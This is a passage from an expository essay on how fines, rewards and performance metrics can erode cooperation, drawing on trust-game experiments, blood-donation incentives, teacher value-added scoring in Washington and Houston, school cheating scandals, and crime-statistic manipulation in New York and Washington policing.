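In Haifa, the researchers chose the fine, not the owners. In ordinary life, somebody decides to threaten a penalty, and the person threatened may draw conclusions from that decision. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) studied this with a trust game in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*. An investor and a trustee, who never learn each other's identity, start with 10 units of money each. The investor sends the trustee any part of the 10 and names the amount they want back. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much or as little as they like. If the investor sends all 10 and the trustee returns 20, both end up with 20, but a selfish trustee returns nothing.

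In one version, with 24 pairs, that was the whole game. In the other, with 45 pairs, investors could announce in advance that the trustee would lose 4 units for returning less than the requested amount. Thirty investors made this threat and 15 chose not to.

| | No fine available | Investor threatened the fine | Investor waived the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sent by the investor | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
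| Units returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Share of the tripled sum returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
| Investor's final earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Investors who threatened the fine ended up with less than the 10 units they could have kept by sending nothing. They also sent less than investors who waived it, but for the same investment and request, the threat still reduced the return by about 4.6 units.

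The threat of a fine did the most harm when investors were greedy. When an investor asked for no more than an equal split of the final earnings, the threat lowered the share trustees returned from 43% to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the investor asked for more, the threat lowered the share from 60% to 22%, and nearly half of the trustees returned nothing.

Investors chose whether to threaten a fine, so the two right-hand columns are not a randomised comparison. Across all 45 pairs, trustees returned an average of about 8.2 units, slightly more than the 7.8 returned when no fine was available. Making a fine available therefore did no clear harm on average. Trustees punished investors who threatened a fine and rewarded those who chose not to, a choice that can signal trust only if the investor could have made the threat. Fehr and Rockenbach later showed 50 new investors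 how trustees had reacted in the first experiment, and 34 of them still chose the threat.

In 2006, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found a similar reaction to control that involved no fine. In their game, a worker with 120 points could transfer some to an employer, who received two points for each one the worker gave up. Before the worker decided, the employer could leave the choice free or impose a low minimum. Workers gave an average of 17.5 points when the minimum was 10, and 23 when the employer set no minimum. The minimum prevented the most selfish choices, but many workers who would have given well over 10 responded by giving less. Falk and Kosfeld called this loss the hidden cost of control.

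Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the size of the effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 students and reported in 2012 that some workers resented the minimum, but that the effort lost was usually too small to outweigh the effort the minimum guaranteed. Fewer workers reduce their effort when a minimum is imposed in online versions than in the laboratory. The reaction therefore looks real, but an employer cannot assume that monitoring will backfire overall.

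### How a reward can spoil a good deed

The trust-game results turn on what a penalty reveals about the person who imposes it. A reward can also change what a good deed reveals about the person who does it. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, built a model of this. A person chooses how much to contribute, a, to make this sum as large as possible:

(vₐ + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + μₐ × E[vₐ | a, y] − μ_y × E[v_y | a, y]

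Here vₐ is how much the person cares about the cause, y is the reward per unit contributed, and v_y is how much the person values money. C(a) is the time and trouble it takes to contribute. The other two terms are about reputation. E[vₐ | a, y] is other people's best guess at how much the person cares about the cause, given what they contributed and the reward offered, and E[v_y | a, y] is the same kind of guess about how much the person values money. The weight μₐ is how much the person wants to look generous, and μ_y is how much they want to avoid looking greedy. Both weights grow when more people can see the contribution.

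With no reward, greedy people have no special reason to contribute, so a large contribution shows that the person cares. With a reward, a large contribution may come from someone who cares or from someone who wants the money, and observers can estimate only the mix of motives. They give the contributor less credit, which weakens one reason to contribute. But the reward also attracts people who want money, so whether total contributions rise or fall depends on which effect is larger.

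Bénabou and Tirole work this out for a population in which generosity and love of money follow independent bell curves. With the numbers from one of their examples, in which nobody minds looking greedy, the average contribution is

4 + 3y + 44 / (1 + 0.04y²)

The 4 comes from concern for the cause, 3y from the appeal of the money, and the last term from the wish to look generous. The 0.04 reflects how much people differ in love of money compared with how much they differ in generosity.

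| Reward (y) | From concern and money | From reputation | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 44.0 | 48.0 |
| 1 | 7 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 19 | 22.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 34 | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| 15 | 49 | 4.4 | 53.4 |

At a reward of 5, a contribution earns half the credit it would earn unpaid. Any reward between about 2 and 12.7 leads to lower contributions than no reward, and a larger one leads to higher contributions. But the example makes reputation extremely important. If the 44 were below about 23, contributions would rise with every increase in the reward. If people also dislike looking greedy, even a tiny reward can lower contributions.

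The model also applies when no one else is watching. People forget their motives more easily than their actions, so they may judge their own character by what they have done, and a reward can make that evidence less reliable too. The Haifa results are harder to explain. The model could account for the fine making punctuality a weaker signal of goodwill, but contributions in the model depend only on the current reward. It therefore predicts that punctuality would recover once the fine ended, which did not happen.

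Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009), in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, tested the role of reputation by varying whether others could see a good deed. They found that money undermines people's wish to look good, so payment is more likely to backfire when the deed is public. This matters for schemes that publish a score and attach benefits to it, such as city points for volunteering.

### Paying for blood

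In 1970, the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors could reduce the supply, and blood donation has been the standard test of this idea since. Bénabou and Tirole cite William Upton's 1973 finding that payment brought in new donors but led regular unpaid donors to give less, much as their model predicts.

In an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson with 238 people, 52% of women and 28% of men were willing to join a blood donor programme without payment. When offered about $7, only 30% of women were willing, while the men's figure rose to 37%, an increase that could be chance. When people could give the $7 to a cancer charity, the women's figure returned to 53%. This fits the reputation explanation, since giving the money away removes the suspicion of greed. But dividing the sample by sex and by three offers left only about 40 people in each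 group, and the experiment measured willingness to join, not actual donations.

Trials that counted actual donations have mostly found the opposite of what Titmuss expected. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed them in 2013 and reported that 18 of 19 rewards, including gift cards and T-shirts, had increased donations. In deciding whether a blood bank should offer a gift card, these trials deserve more weight than what people say they would do. The rewards could still have reduced some people's goodwill, with the extra donors more than making up for the loss.

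Evidence on vaccination, which also protects other people, is similar. In a Swedish trial, offering people about $24 for a first COVID-19 dose raised uptake by about four percentage points. A 2023 follow-up in *Nature* found no later harm, such as less willingness to take further doses.

Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments on incentives and social motives in 2012. They found cases where incentives weakened people's concern for others, an effect called crowding out, and cases where incentives strengthened it. Often the incentive still worked, but less well than it would have on purely selfish people. A manager who sees total cooperation rise can therefore miss the crowding out.

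### When crowding out appears

Fines and monitoring can reduce goodwill only in people who have some to begin with. The fines in the contract experiment reduced performance only among those who cared about others. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control*, found a similar effect when they introduced a control mechanism for online workers partway through a job. Performance fell, mainly among workers who had motives other than pay. It fell on difficult tasks but not on simple ones, which is a problem for an employer if the difficult work is also the most valuable.

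Small incentives are riskier than large ones. Gneezy and Rustichini describe an experiment in which students received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an intelligence test. Some were also promised 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. Those promised 0.1 shekels did worst, below even those promised nothing extra. Schoolchildren collecting for charity, a task closer to cooperation, also raised less when they had a financial incentive. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have made the Haifa parents punctual, but such a fine might not have made them considerate.

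The effect of a charge also depends on what people think it is for. In the trust game, a threat did the most damage when an investor made it out of greed, and in later experiments the hidden costs of control disappeared when workers saw the monitoring as legitimate. A charge that people accept as fair may even strengthen a norm. In 2002, after a publicity campaign, Ireland introduced a charge of 15 cents per plastic shopping bag, and use fell by more than 90%. The cost alone seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the charge was so small.

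The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine is the closest comparison with Haifa. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that the town began fining parents for late pick-ups at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained that the fine was justified because lateness caused trouble for the staff. The mayor told the council about a parent who had been seen shopping, then arrived an hour late and did not apologise. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude the child.

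Deschamps and Pénin think this combination kept the parents' sense of duty alive. It would also have worked on parents with no sense of duty, because they knew they risked exclusion, a worse penalty than a fine. Lateness was already much rarer than in Haifa, at about 0.6% of pick-ups, and the town had no comparison group. Because the town introduced every feature at once, its success cannot show whether the Haifa parents had lost their goodwill or their fear of a penalty worse than a fine.

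## Schools: scoring teachers by test results and students by teamwork

Scoring teachers is harder than counting late parents at a day-care centre, because students start the year knowing different amounts and learn from many people besides their teacher. In the 2000s and 2010s, many American school districts used statistics to isolate each teacher's contribution, and some used the results to decide pay and dismissals. Teachers also learn part of their craft from colleagues, and this scoring could damage that cooperation.

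### Predicted and actual results

A value-added score is a statistical estimate of how much a teacher raised students' test results above the predicted level. *IMPACT* (2012), a District of Columbia Public Schools (DCPS) handbook for teachers, explains the calculation. Statisticians use this year's results across the city to estimate what a student with a given score last year would typically get. They adjust for poverty, disability, attendance and the make-up of the class, then average the predictions for each teacher's students. In the handbook's example, a class with a likely score of 60 scores 65, so its teacher earns +5. A teacher whose class was likely to score 45 and scored 50 also earns +5, so taking on weaker students need not lower a teacher's score.

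The predictions come from other teachers' students in the same year, so the score compares each teacher with those other teachers. Suppose a scheme compares only four teachers, all with similar students. Anna has the best lessons and gives them to the other three. Their classes each gain 4 points, while her own class scores the same as before.

| Teacher | Class result if Anna keeps her lessons | Value-added | Class result if Anna shares them | Value-added |
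|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 65 | +5 | 65 | +2 |
| Ben | 60 | 0 | 64 | +1 |
| Carla | 58 | −2 | 62 | −1 |
| David | 57 | −3 | 61 | −2 |

The average result rises from 60 to 63, and the predicted score rises with it. Anna's score falls by 3 points even though her students learned just as much. Her lead over Ben shrinks from 5 points to 1, so if only the top teacher gets a bonus, a couple of absent students could be enough for her to lose it. The same arithmetic applies to companies that rank their employees.

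How much a teacher loses by sharing depends heavily on the size of the comparison group. Washington had roughly 450 teachers with value-added scores. If 90 of them taught the same grade, Anna's help would raise the average for that grade by only 0.13 points. A citywide comparison would therefore barely lower her score, but it would give her no credit for the 12 points her colleagues' classes gained. She also could have spent the hour on her own class instead of explaining her lessons to colleagues. In a large district, effort diversion is a more realistic worry than rivalry, which matters more when a school ranks its own staff.

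### What teachers learn from colleagues

Jackson and Bruegmann (2009), in *Teaching Students and Teaching Each Other*, measured how much a teacher's colleagues affect the test results of that teacher's students. They used about 1.37 million yearly student records from primary schools in North Carolina. They estimated each teacher's value-added from results up to 2000. Then, as teachers moved in and out of schools from 2001 to 2006, they checked whether a given teacher's students did better in years when the other teachers in the same grade were stronger. They also compared different grades in the same school and year to rule out changes that affected the whole school.

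When the average quality of a teacher's colleagues rose by one standard deviation, that teacher's students gained about 0.04 standard deviations in maths and 0.026 in reading. For a mid-ranked student, the maths gain is less than two percentile places. The effect accumulated, reaching 0.078 in maths and 0.072 in reading if the better colleagues stayed for the current year and the two before it. A typical teacher had three colleagues in the same grade. Replacing one of those colleagues with a much better teacher helped the typical teacher's students between a tenth and a fifth as much as replacing their own teacher would.

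Several findings suggest that teachers were learning from good colleagues and weren't just working harder alongside them. Past colleagues still mattered after they left. In maths, first-year teachers benefited most. Future colleagues made no clear difference, as one would expect if the effect is real. Colleagues from the previous two years accounted for about a fifth of the differences between teachers.

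Nobody assigned these teachers to colleagues at random. Jackson and Bruegmann also never observed anyone sharing a lesson, and good colleagues may instead have prompted teachers to learn elsewhere. The estimates compare better colleagues with worse ones, so they don't measure how much students would lose if all sharing stopped. Jackson and Bruegmann warn that paying teachers for their performance relative to their peers may harm learning between colleagues, but they did not test this.

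### Washington's IMPACT system

Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT in 2009 under Michelle Rhee, who ran the city's schools. It rated teachers by combining test results with a score for how well they supported the school community. The weights depended on whether a teacher taught a subject and grade with the necessary test data, and about 83% of general-education teachers did not.

| Component | Teachers with value-added scores, 2009–12 | Other teachers, 2009–12 | Teachers with value-added scores, 2012–13 |
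|---|---|---|---|
| Individual value-added | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| Classroom observation | 35% | 75% | 40% |
| Learning goals agreed with the school's administrators | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Commitment to the school community | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Value-added of the whole school | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Each component was scored from 1 to 4, and the weighted total ranged from 100 to 400. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) describes the consequences of these scores in the first three years. The district immediately dismissed teachers who scored below 175, and dismissed those who scored between 175 and 249 two years in a row. Teachers who scored at least 350 got a bonus of up to $25,000, and those who did so two years in a row got a permanent pay rise of up to $27,000 a year.

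The school-community score was a serious attempt to measure cooperation. Twice a year, an administrator rated each teacher on a written scale. In the 2012 version, only one of the scale's five standards concerned working with colleagues on teaching. The others covered school initiatives, support for special education and English learners, high expectations, and relations with families. Moving up one level on working with colleagues therefore added 2 points to a teacher's total, compared with 35 for moving up one level on value-added.

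An administrator can see who speaks at meetings and who signs up as a mentor, but is less likely to notice teachers sharing a lesson plan over lunch. Still, DCPS dropped the whole-school component in 2012, explaining that the school-community score "adequately captured" collaboration. The change removed the only part of the formula that rewarded teachers for their colleagues' test results.

### What the threats and bonuses did

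A teacher who scored 249 was probably much like one who scored 251, but only the first risked dismissal the following year. Dee and Wyckoff therefore estimated the effect of the threat by comparing teachers just below and just above 250. They made the same comparison at 350, where teachers qualified for the chance of a permanent pay rise.

The threat of dismissal had no clear effect in the first year. By the second, the district had shown that it would dismiss teachers with two low ratings, and the share of threatened teachers who left voluntarily was about 11 percentage points higher than the roughly 20% who would have left anyway. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points (about 0.27 standard deviations) higher the next year than similar teachers who faced no threat. At the upper cutoff, the chance of a pay rise seemed to add 10.9 points, but this estimate shrank to a statistically unclear 4.3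 when Dee and Wyckoff looked only at teachers within 20 points of the cutoff.

The gains among threatened teachers are more convincing, because these teachers' students did better on the city's test, which administrators didn't mark. The high scorers improved only on parts of the score that someone judged by eye or that the school approved, so some of their gain may have come from generous scoring. But Dee and Wyckoff point out that outside observers recorded about the same improvement in teaching as principals did. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal reviewer of education research, decided that the paper didn't meet its standards because it lacked information about which teachers had dropped out of the data and how comparable the groups were at the start. Dee and Wyckoff (2015) reported the same main estimates in the journal version.

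The school-community score is the most relevant result for cooperation. It didn't change among teachers threatened with dismissal, and it went up by 0.09 on the four-point scale among teachers who could earn a pay rise. If strong incentives had made teachers visibly less helpful, the score would probably have fallen. But the score was itself part of the target, and a principal who liked a teacher could raise it. Everyone in the comparison also worked under IMPACT, so the study can't show whether teachers shared less than they had before 2009.

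### Houston's secret formula

Houston went further than Washington in relying on test results alone. The district bought its value-added scores from SAS, a software company, and used them first for bonuses and then, from about 2011, for dismissals. At one point it aimed to remove 85% of the teachers whose scores it classed as ineffective. SAS treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score.

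The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, rejected its claim that using the scores at all was irrational. But he let its due-process claim go to trial, because teachers facing dismissal had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were correct. The district had admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's data, since it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score. The parties settled that October, and Houston agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

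The court ruled on fairness and did not consider whether teachers had stopped helping one another. However, secrecy may well make teachers less willing to share. Anna could work out that sharing a lesson in a large district would barely affect her own score, but a Houston teacher who knew only that the scores were relative could not, and might reasonably have kept a good lesson private to be safe.

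Clarin Collins surveyed teachers under this system for *Houston, We Have a Problem* (2014), and many said it encouraged competition and discouraged collaboration. This is the most direct testimony that cooperation was lost, but the teachers had good reasons to dislike the system, and there was no earlier survey for comparison.

A better test would repeat Jackson and Bruegmann's analysis in a district that had introduced individual rewards. If teachers had stopped sharing, having a strong colleague should improve a teacher's results less than it did before. Districts already keep most of the records needed, because they use them to calculate value-added scores. Until someone does this analysis, the only support for the claim that value-added scores reduced cooperation among teachers is a plausible mechanism and what teachers say.

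### Teacher scoring in 2026

Districts and states have since reduced the weight of test results, mostly for reasons other than cooperation. A 2015 law ended federal pressure on states to use them. According to the National Council on Teacher Quality, a research and advocacy group, the number of states that required evaluations to include student growth fell from 43 in 2015 to 30 in 2022. In New Jersey, the test-based growth score counts for 5% of a teacher's evaluation in 2026–27, according to the state school boards association's *NJDOE provides 26-27 educator evaluation rubric weights*.

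IMPACT has survived in a milder form. DCPS left value-added out of the ratings in 2014–15 while it changed tests, and later brought it back at 35%. According to DCPS's *IMPACT Review Evolutions to IMPACT* (2022), the district then cut the weight to 25% and began averaging two years of scores, so the weight was zero in 2022–23 while it collected the first year. The district said many teachers associated the measure with stress. In the same review, the district found unequal results for white teachers and teachers of colour, and it checked schools' versions of the school-community scale for wording that might encourage bias, a weakness of any cooperation score that depends on one person's judgement.

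DCPS has posted IMPACT guidebooks for 2026–27, so the system remains in use. A working group on the district's educator evaluations is due to meet on 14 December 2026, according to DC Day Night's *Notice of Meeting of DCPS Educator Evaluation and Performance Working Group* (2026).

### Colleagues who changed answers together

Test pressure can also produce unwelcome cooperation. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used test answers from the 1990s to look for cheating by Chicago teachers. They reasoned that a teacher who fills in answers after a test leaves two traces. The class's scores jump one year and drop back the next, because the students never learned the material. The answer sheets also contain strange patterns, such as a dozen students giving the same run of correct answers to hard questions after missing easy ones.

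A brilliant teacher could also cause a jump in scores, but the answers would show no strange patterns and the students would keep most of their gains. Jacob and Levitt therefore looked for classes with both extreme answer patterns and an extreme jump in scores that later faded. If one class in 20 is extreme on each measure and the two are unrelated, only one in 400 should be extreme on both. They found far more than that, and estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of primary-school classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because the method misses careful cheats. Cheating became more common when Chicago raised the stakes of the tests in 1996, particularly in low-scoring classes.

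In 2002 the Chicago school district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classes under outside supervision a few weeks after the original test. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a year's worth of progress on average, while classes that had made large gains with ordinary answer patterns kept most of their gains.

Chicago's cheats may mostly have worked alone, but in Atlanta groups of teachers and administrators erased wrong answers and filled in the right ones. State investigators reported in 2011 that they had found cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed. At one school, teachers took the answer sheets to a colleague's home and spent part of a weekend correcting them. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering.

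The investigators described a culture of fear, in which principals humiliated teachers with low results and the district retaliated against people who reported cheating. The teachers who met that weekend still trusted one another, and each took a risk for the group. They might have scored highly on an index of how well staff worked together. But their cooperation harmed students, who could miss out on extra help because their scores were falsely high.

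Atlanta had also given every employee of a school that met its targets a bonus of up to $2,000. A bonus for the whole school encourages teachers to share good lessons, but it also discourages them from exposing a colleague's cheating, because everyone would lose money.

### Bonuses for the whole school

If the four teachers in the example were paid by their average result, Anna's gift would raise that average by 3 points, and she would gain along with the others. The teachers Jackson and Bruegmann studied already shared a reward, because North Carolina had paid bonuses to all the teachers in successful schools since the 1990s.

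The drawback is free-riding. If Anna works harder and raises her class by 4 points, the average for four teachers rises by 1. In a school with 50 teachers it rises by 0.08, and she would collect almost the same bonus without the extra work.

New York City began testing group bonuses in 2007 in about 200 disadvantaged schools chosen by lottery. A school that met its target received $3,000 per teacher, and a committee of staff and administrators decided how to divide the money. Most committees chose nearly equal shares. The economist Roland Fryer found that the scheme did not raise achievement and may have lowered it, especially in larger schools. A separate evaluation by the research organisation RAND found no change in teachers' reported attitudes or behaviour. The city ended the programme in 2011.

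Sarena Goodman and Lesley Turner (2013) looked for free-riding in the same trial. They expected a bonus to work better where fewer teachers share responsibility for the tested results. Maths results improved in schools with few such teachers, but not in schools with many. This supports the free-riding explanation, though small schools may differ in other ways, such as how easily colleagues can watch one another. The bonuses were also modest, and schools outside the scheme faced much of the same pressure to raise results.

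Scott Imberman and Michael Lovenheim found a similar pattern in Houston, which also paid bonuses to teams of high-school teachers. Students did better when their teacher taught a larger share of the students who counted towards the team's bonus.

Other trials give little reason to expect much from group bonuses in American schools. Dee and Wyckoff cite one in Texas that offered up to $6,000 and had no detectable effect on results or on teachers' attitudes and practices. In another, near Chicago, ordinary individual and group bonuses of up to $8,000 both failed, but results improved substantially when the experimenters presented the bonus as money teachers could lose. Individual bonuses of up to $15,000 also had no measurable effect in Nashville, so free-riding can't explain all the failures.

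Evidence from rural India was more encouraging. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011) tested group and individual bonuses in schools that typically had three to five teachers, and both raised test results. The two did equally well in the first year, but individual bonuses did better after that. Group bonuses therefore seem most promising for small teams, such as the teachers of a single grade, where each person's effort makes a visible difference.

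### PISA's test of teamwork

Students' cooperation is even harder to score. If one student in a group of four solves a problem, the other three may have helped or just stayed out of the way. A student's score would also depend on who else was in the group.

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, dealt with this in 2015 by replacing the teammates with computer programs, so every student met the same partners and the scores were comparable. About 125,000 students in 52 countries and regions took the test. Each student worked on a shared problem with one or more simulated partners and chose messages to them from a prepared list. A partner might misunderstand the task or go off topic, and the student earned points for noticing and choosing a reply that got the group back on track. Singapore scored highest, and girls outscored boys in every country.

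This measures skill rather than willingness to give something up for others. The student loses nothing by helping a simulated partner, which gains nothing from the help. A selfish student who knows what a good teammate would write can score as well as a generous one. The results also correlated closely with students' scores in reading, maths and science.

To check whether the artificial partners distorted the results, Katharina Herborn and colleagues (2020) gave the tasks to 386 German students, some of whom worked with classmates instead of programs. Students solved the tasks about equally well either way. This is reassuring about the programs, but the students with human partners still did the same structured tasks, so the result is little evidence of how they would behave in a project that lasts for weeks.

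PISA has not repeated the test, and individual students had nothing to gain from a high score, so the results provide no evidence about what happens when schools make teamwork a target.

### When teammates grade each other

University teachers who set group projects often ask students to rate one another's contributions. A common formula multiplies the group's mark by the student's average rating and divides by the group's average rating. Suppose a group of four earns 60. Three members worked hard and receive ratings of 4 out of 5, while the fourth did little and receives a 2. The group's average is 3.5, so the three get 68.6 and the fourth gets 34.3.

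Students can instead agree to give everyone a 5. Then all four get 60, and the ratings don't show who did the work. The formula gives the three who worked a reason to refuse, since each would lose 8.6 marks. If the teacher added the ratings to the group's mark instead, all four would gain from the agreement and nobody would have a reason to break it.

Friends can also abuse the formula by colluding. Suppose all four students worked equally hard and deserve 60. Three friends give one another a 5 and the fourth student a 1, while the fourth honestly gives everyone a 5. The friends get 75 each and the fourth gets 15. Since the marks always add up to 240, one student's mark can rise only if another's falls, much as Anna loses when her colleagues improve. CATME, a widely used program for peer ratings, alerts teachers to patterns that suggest a clique.

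Such agreements may be less common than teachers fear. Douglas Magin (2001) looked for students who traded favours when rating each other's group work, and found that this explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings. But an agreement to give everyone the same high rating would be harder to detect, because generous friends and a group that worked well together produce the same ratings.

Peer ratings may improve cooperation. Charles Brooks and Janice Ammons (2003) had business students rate one another early, repeatedly and on specific criteria, and the students reported less free-riding. But those reports came from students whose marks depended on the ratings. A stronger test would randomly assign some groups to go without ratings, then observe how much students in both sets of groups helped someone who had no say in their marks.

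## Policing: crime counts, stop counts and the public's willingness to help

Police learn of most crimes only when somebody reports them, so a force that scores itself by its crime figures is partly measuring the public's willingness to report crime.

### How a crime count is made

A burglary enters the statistics if the victim reports it and an officer then records it as a burglary. Suppose 1,000 offences happen in a district in a year, victims report 60% of them, and officers record 90% of those reports. The count is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.9, or 540. If people lose confidence in the police and report only 45%, the count drops to 405, which looks like a 25% improvement even though there were still 1,000 offences.

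| | Offences | Share reported | Share of reports recorded | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 60% | 90% | 540 |
| Crime falls | 750 | 60% | 90% | 405 |
| Victims report less | 1,000 | 45% | 90% | 405 |
| Officers record less | 1,000 | 60% | 67.5% | 405 |
| Victims report more | 1,000 | 75% | 90% | 675 |

A commander judged by the count gets the same credit for all three ways of reaching 405. The count is even more misleading in the last row, where a commander who wins people's trust appears to have let crime rise by a quarter.

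Roughly half of violent crime in the United States is never reported to the police. According to PolitiFact, victims' reasons include fear of retribution, doubt that the police can help and reluctance to get the offender into trouble. Police learn of most murders because a body is hard to overlook, and owners usually report stolen cars because insurers ask them to. Researchers therefore use murder and car theft figures to check the figures for other crimes.

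### CompStat

The New York City Police Department introduced CompStat in 1994. The system combined computerised crime figures for each precinct with regular meetings at headquarters, where senior officers questioned precinct commanders about their numbers and plans. Before then, the figures often arrived months late, and few commanders had to answer for them.

Murders in New York City fell from 1,946 in 1993 to 633 in 1998. Franklin Zimring, a criminologist, checked the police figures against death records and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found that the declines were real. He argued in 2011 that changes in policing probably explained a good part of the city's unusually long fall in crime. But murders had started falling before CompStat, the city had hired thousands more officers, the crack epidemic was fading, and crime was falling across the country. In 2005, Richard Rosenfeld,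 Robert Fornango and Eric Baumer adjusted for differences of this kind and found that New York's drop in homicide was not clearly larger than that of other big cities. CompStat may well have helped, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman, a political scientist, asked former officers how the meetings had affected the crime figures. In 2008 they wrote to 1,197 retired officers ranked captain or above, and 491 replied. More than a hundred said that pressure to show lower crime had led to unethical changes in crime reports. Some described searching online for low prices for stolen goods, so that a theft could be valued below $1,000, the threshold for a serious offence. Others described commanders who went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing a complaint. In 2012 Eterno and Silverman emailed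 4,069 retired officers of all ranks and got 1,962 replies. About half of those who had retired since 2002 said they personally knew of manipulated reports.

More than half of the people contacted for the surveys did not reply, and officers with a grievance may have been keener to answer. A hundred officers who know of manipulation may also be remembering the same few incidents, so the surveys can't show how many reports were false. On the other hand, retired officers have little to fear from telling the truth. A review the department commissioned concluded in 2013 that misclassification might have appreciably affected some of its crime rates. This is compatible with Zimring's findings, because he checked offences that are hard to hide, while the retired officers mostly described thefts and assaults, which are easy to play down.

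Talking a victim out of a complaint does more harm than misclassifying the crime. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded his superiors in 2008 and 2009, and an internal inquiry later confirmed that his precinct had failed to record crimes people tried to report. Those victims may not report the next crime, and the count would then fall again without any further manipulation.

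### Counting stops

Commanders also needed to show that their officers were busy, and street stops are easy to count. New York officers recorded about 97,000 stops in 2002 and about 686,000 in 2011. Nearly nine in ten stops between 2004 and 2012 ended without an arrest or a summons. In 2013 a federal judge, Shira Scheindlin, ruled the city's stop practices unconstitutional. She found that the department had pressed officers for more stops without adequately checking whether the stops were lawful.

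Two surveys link more frequent stops to less willingness to help the police. Tom Tyler, Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller (2014) surveyed 1,261 New York men aged 18 to 26. Those who had experienced or seen more stops regarded the police as less legitimate, and men who held that view were less willing to cooperate. The number of stops mattered mainly through the men's judgements about whether officers had acted fairly and lawfully. In a survey of young people in heavily policed neighbourhoods by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, each additional stop in a year was associated with an 8% drop in the likelihood that a person would report a violent crime against them.

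These are correlations, and factors other than the stops could explain them. Young men who already dislike the police may behave in ways that attract attention, or remember stops more bitterly. Neighbourhoods with many stops also have more violence, which is itself a reason to distrust the police or to fear being seen talking to them. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that research had not established that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. The surveys also record only what people say they would do, and someone who says "never" may still call the police after a break-in.

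Amy Lerman and Vesla Weaver measured actual behaviour instead by counting calls to 311, New York's line for non-emergency city services. Residents called more in areas with many stops, but less where the stops more often involved searches or force. This fits the idea that how police conduct stops matters more than how many they make, although reporting a broken street light is not the same as helping the police.

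Experiments on police courtesy have given mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues had officers follow a script at randomly chosen roadside breath tests. The script explained the test and invited questions, and drivers who heard it thought better of the police. When Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried something similar in Scotland, drivers became less satisfied, apparently in part because officers who felt badly treated by their own managers carried out the experiment poorly. A department that simply orders its officers to be polite may therefore not gain much trust.

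### Washington's nine categories

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began adopting elements of CompStat in 2002, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). Its public daily crime report covers nine categories, which congressional investigators describe as felonies: homicide, serious sexual abuse, assault with a dangerous weapon, robbery, burglary, motor vehicle theft, theft from a car, other theft and arson. The report omits many other offences, some of them violent, so an officer can remove an incident from the published figures by classifying it as one of those offences.

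| Incident | Published label | Label outside the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fires a gun and hits nobody | Assault with a dangerous weapon | Endangerment with a firearm |
| A resident finds the door open and the television gone | Burglary | Unlawful entry (with a separate theft) |
| Someone takes goods from a shop | Theft | Taking property without right |

Some incidents do belong in the right-hand column. A person who fires into the air has not necessarily assaulted anyone, so investigators have to read each report to tell whether the label is accurate or was chosen for convenience.

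In May 2025 the department placed Michael Pulliam, who commanded one of its seven districts, on leave over changes to crime data. He denied wrongdoing. In August President Trump declared a crime emergency, took temporary control of the city's police and called its crime figures fake. They showed violent crime down 35% in 2024. People with very different reasons for wanting the figures to be right or wrong then ran several investigations.

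Republican staff interviewed eight current and suspended police commanders for the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025). One commander had reported a shooting with no injuries as an assault with a dangerous weapon, and an executive assistant chief sent word that it was endangerment with a firearm. Another took over a district and found break-ins recorded as unlawful entries. Commanders blamed pressure from the chief, Pamela Smith. They faced questions about their figures five times a week, twice in person and three times by video. After a run of robberies in one district, Smith told its commander to brief first and demanded to know how they could have happened. "I did feel like I did the robberies," the commander said. According to the Republican staff, commanders were both pressured and instructed to classify crimes as lesser offenses.

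The meetings also seem to have damaged cooperation among the commanders. One said that under earlier chiefs the briefings had been a way to think through crime problems together. Now people saw honest disagreement as disloyalty, and an outspoken assistant chief was transferred to the department's technology bureau. People of many ranks later told staff of the D.C. Office of the Inspector General that trust was limited, information stayed within small groups and colleagues were reluctant to raise concerns. Nobody had measured trust in the department beforehand, but people who had worked under both systems described a change, which is better evidence than a single bad report.

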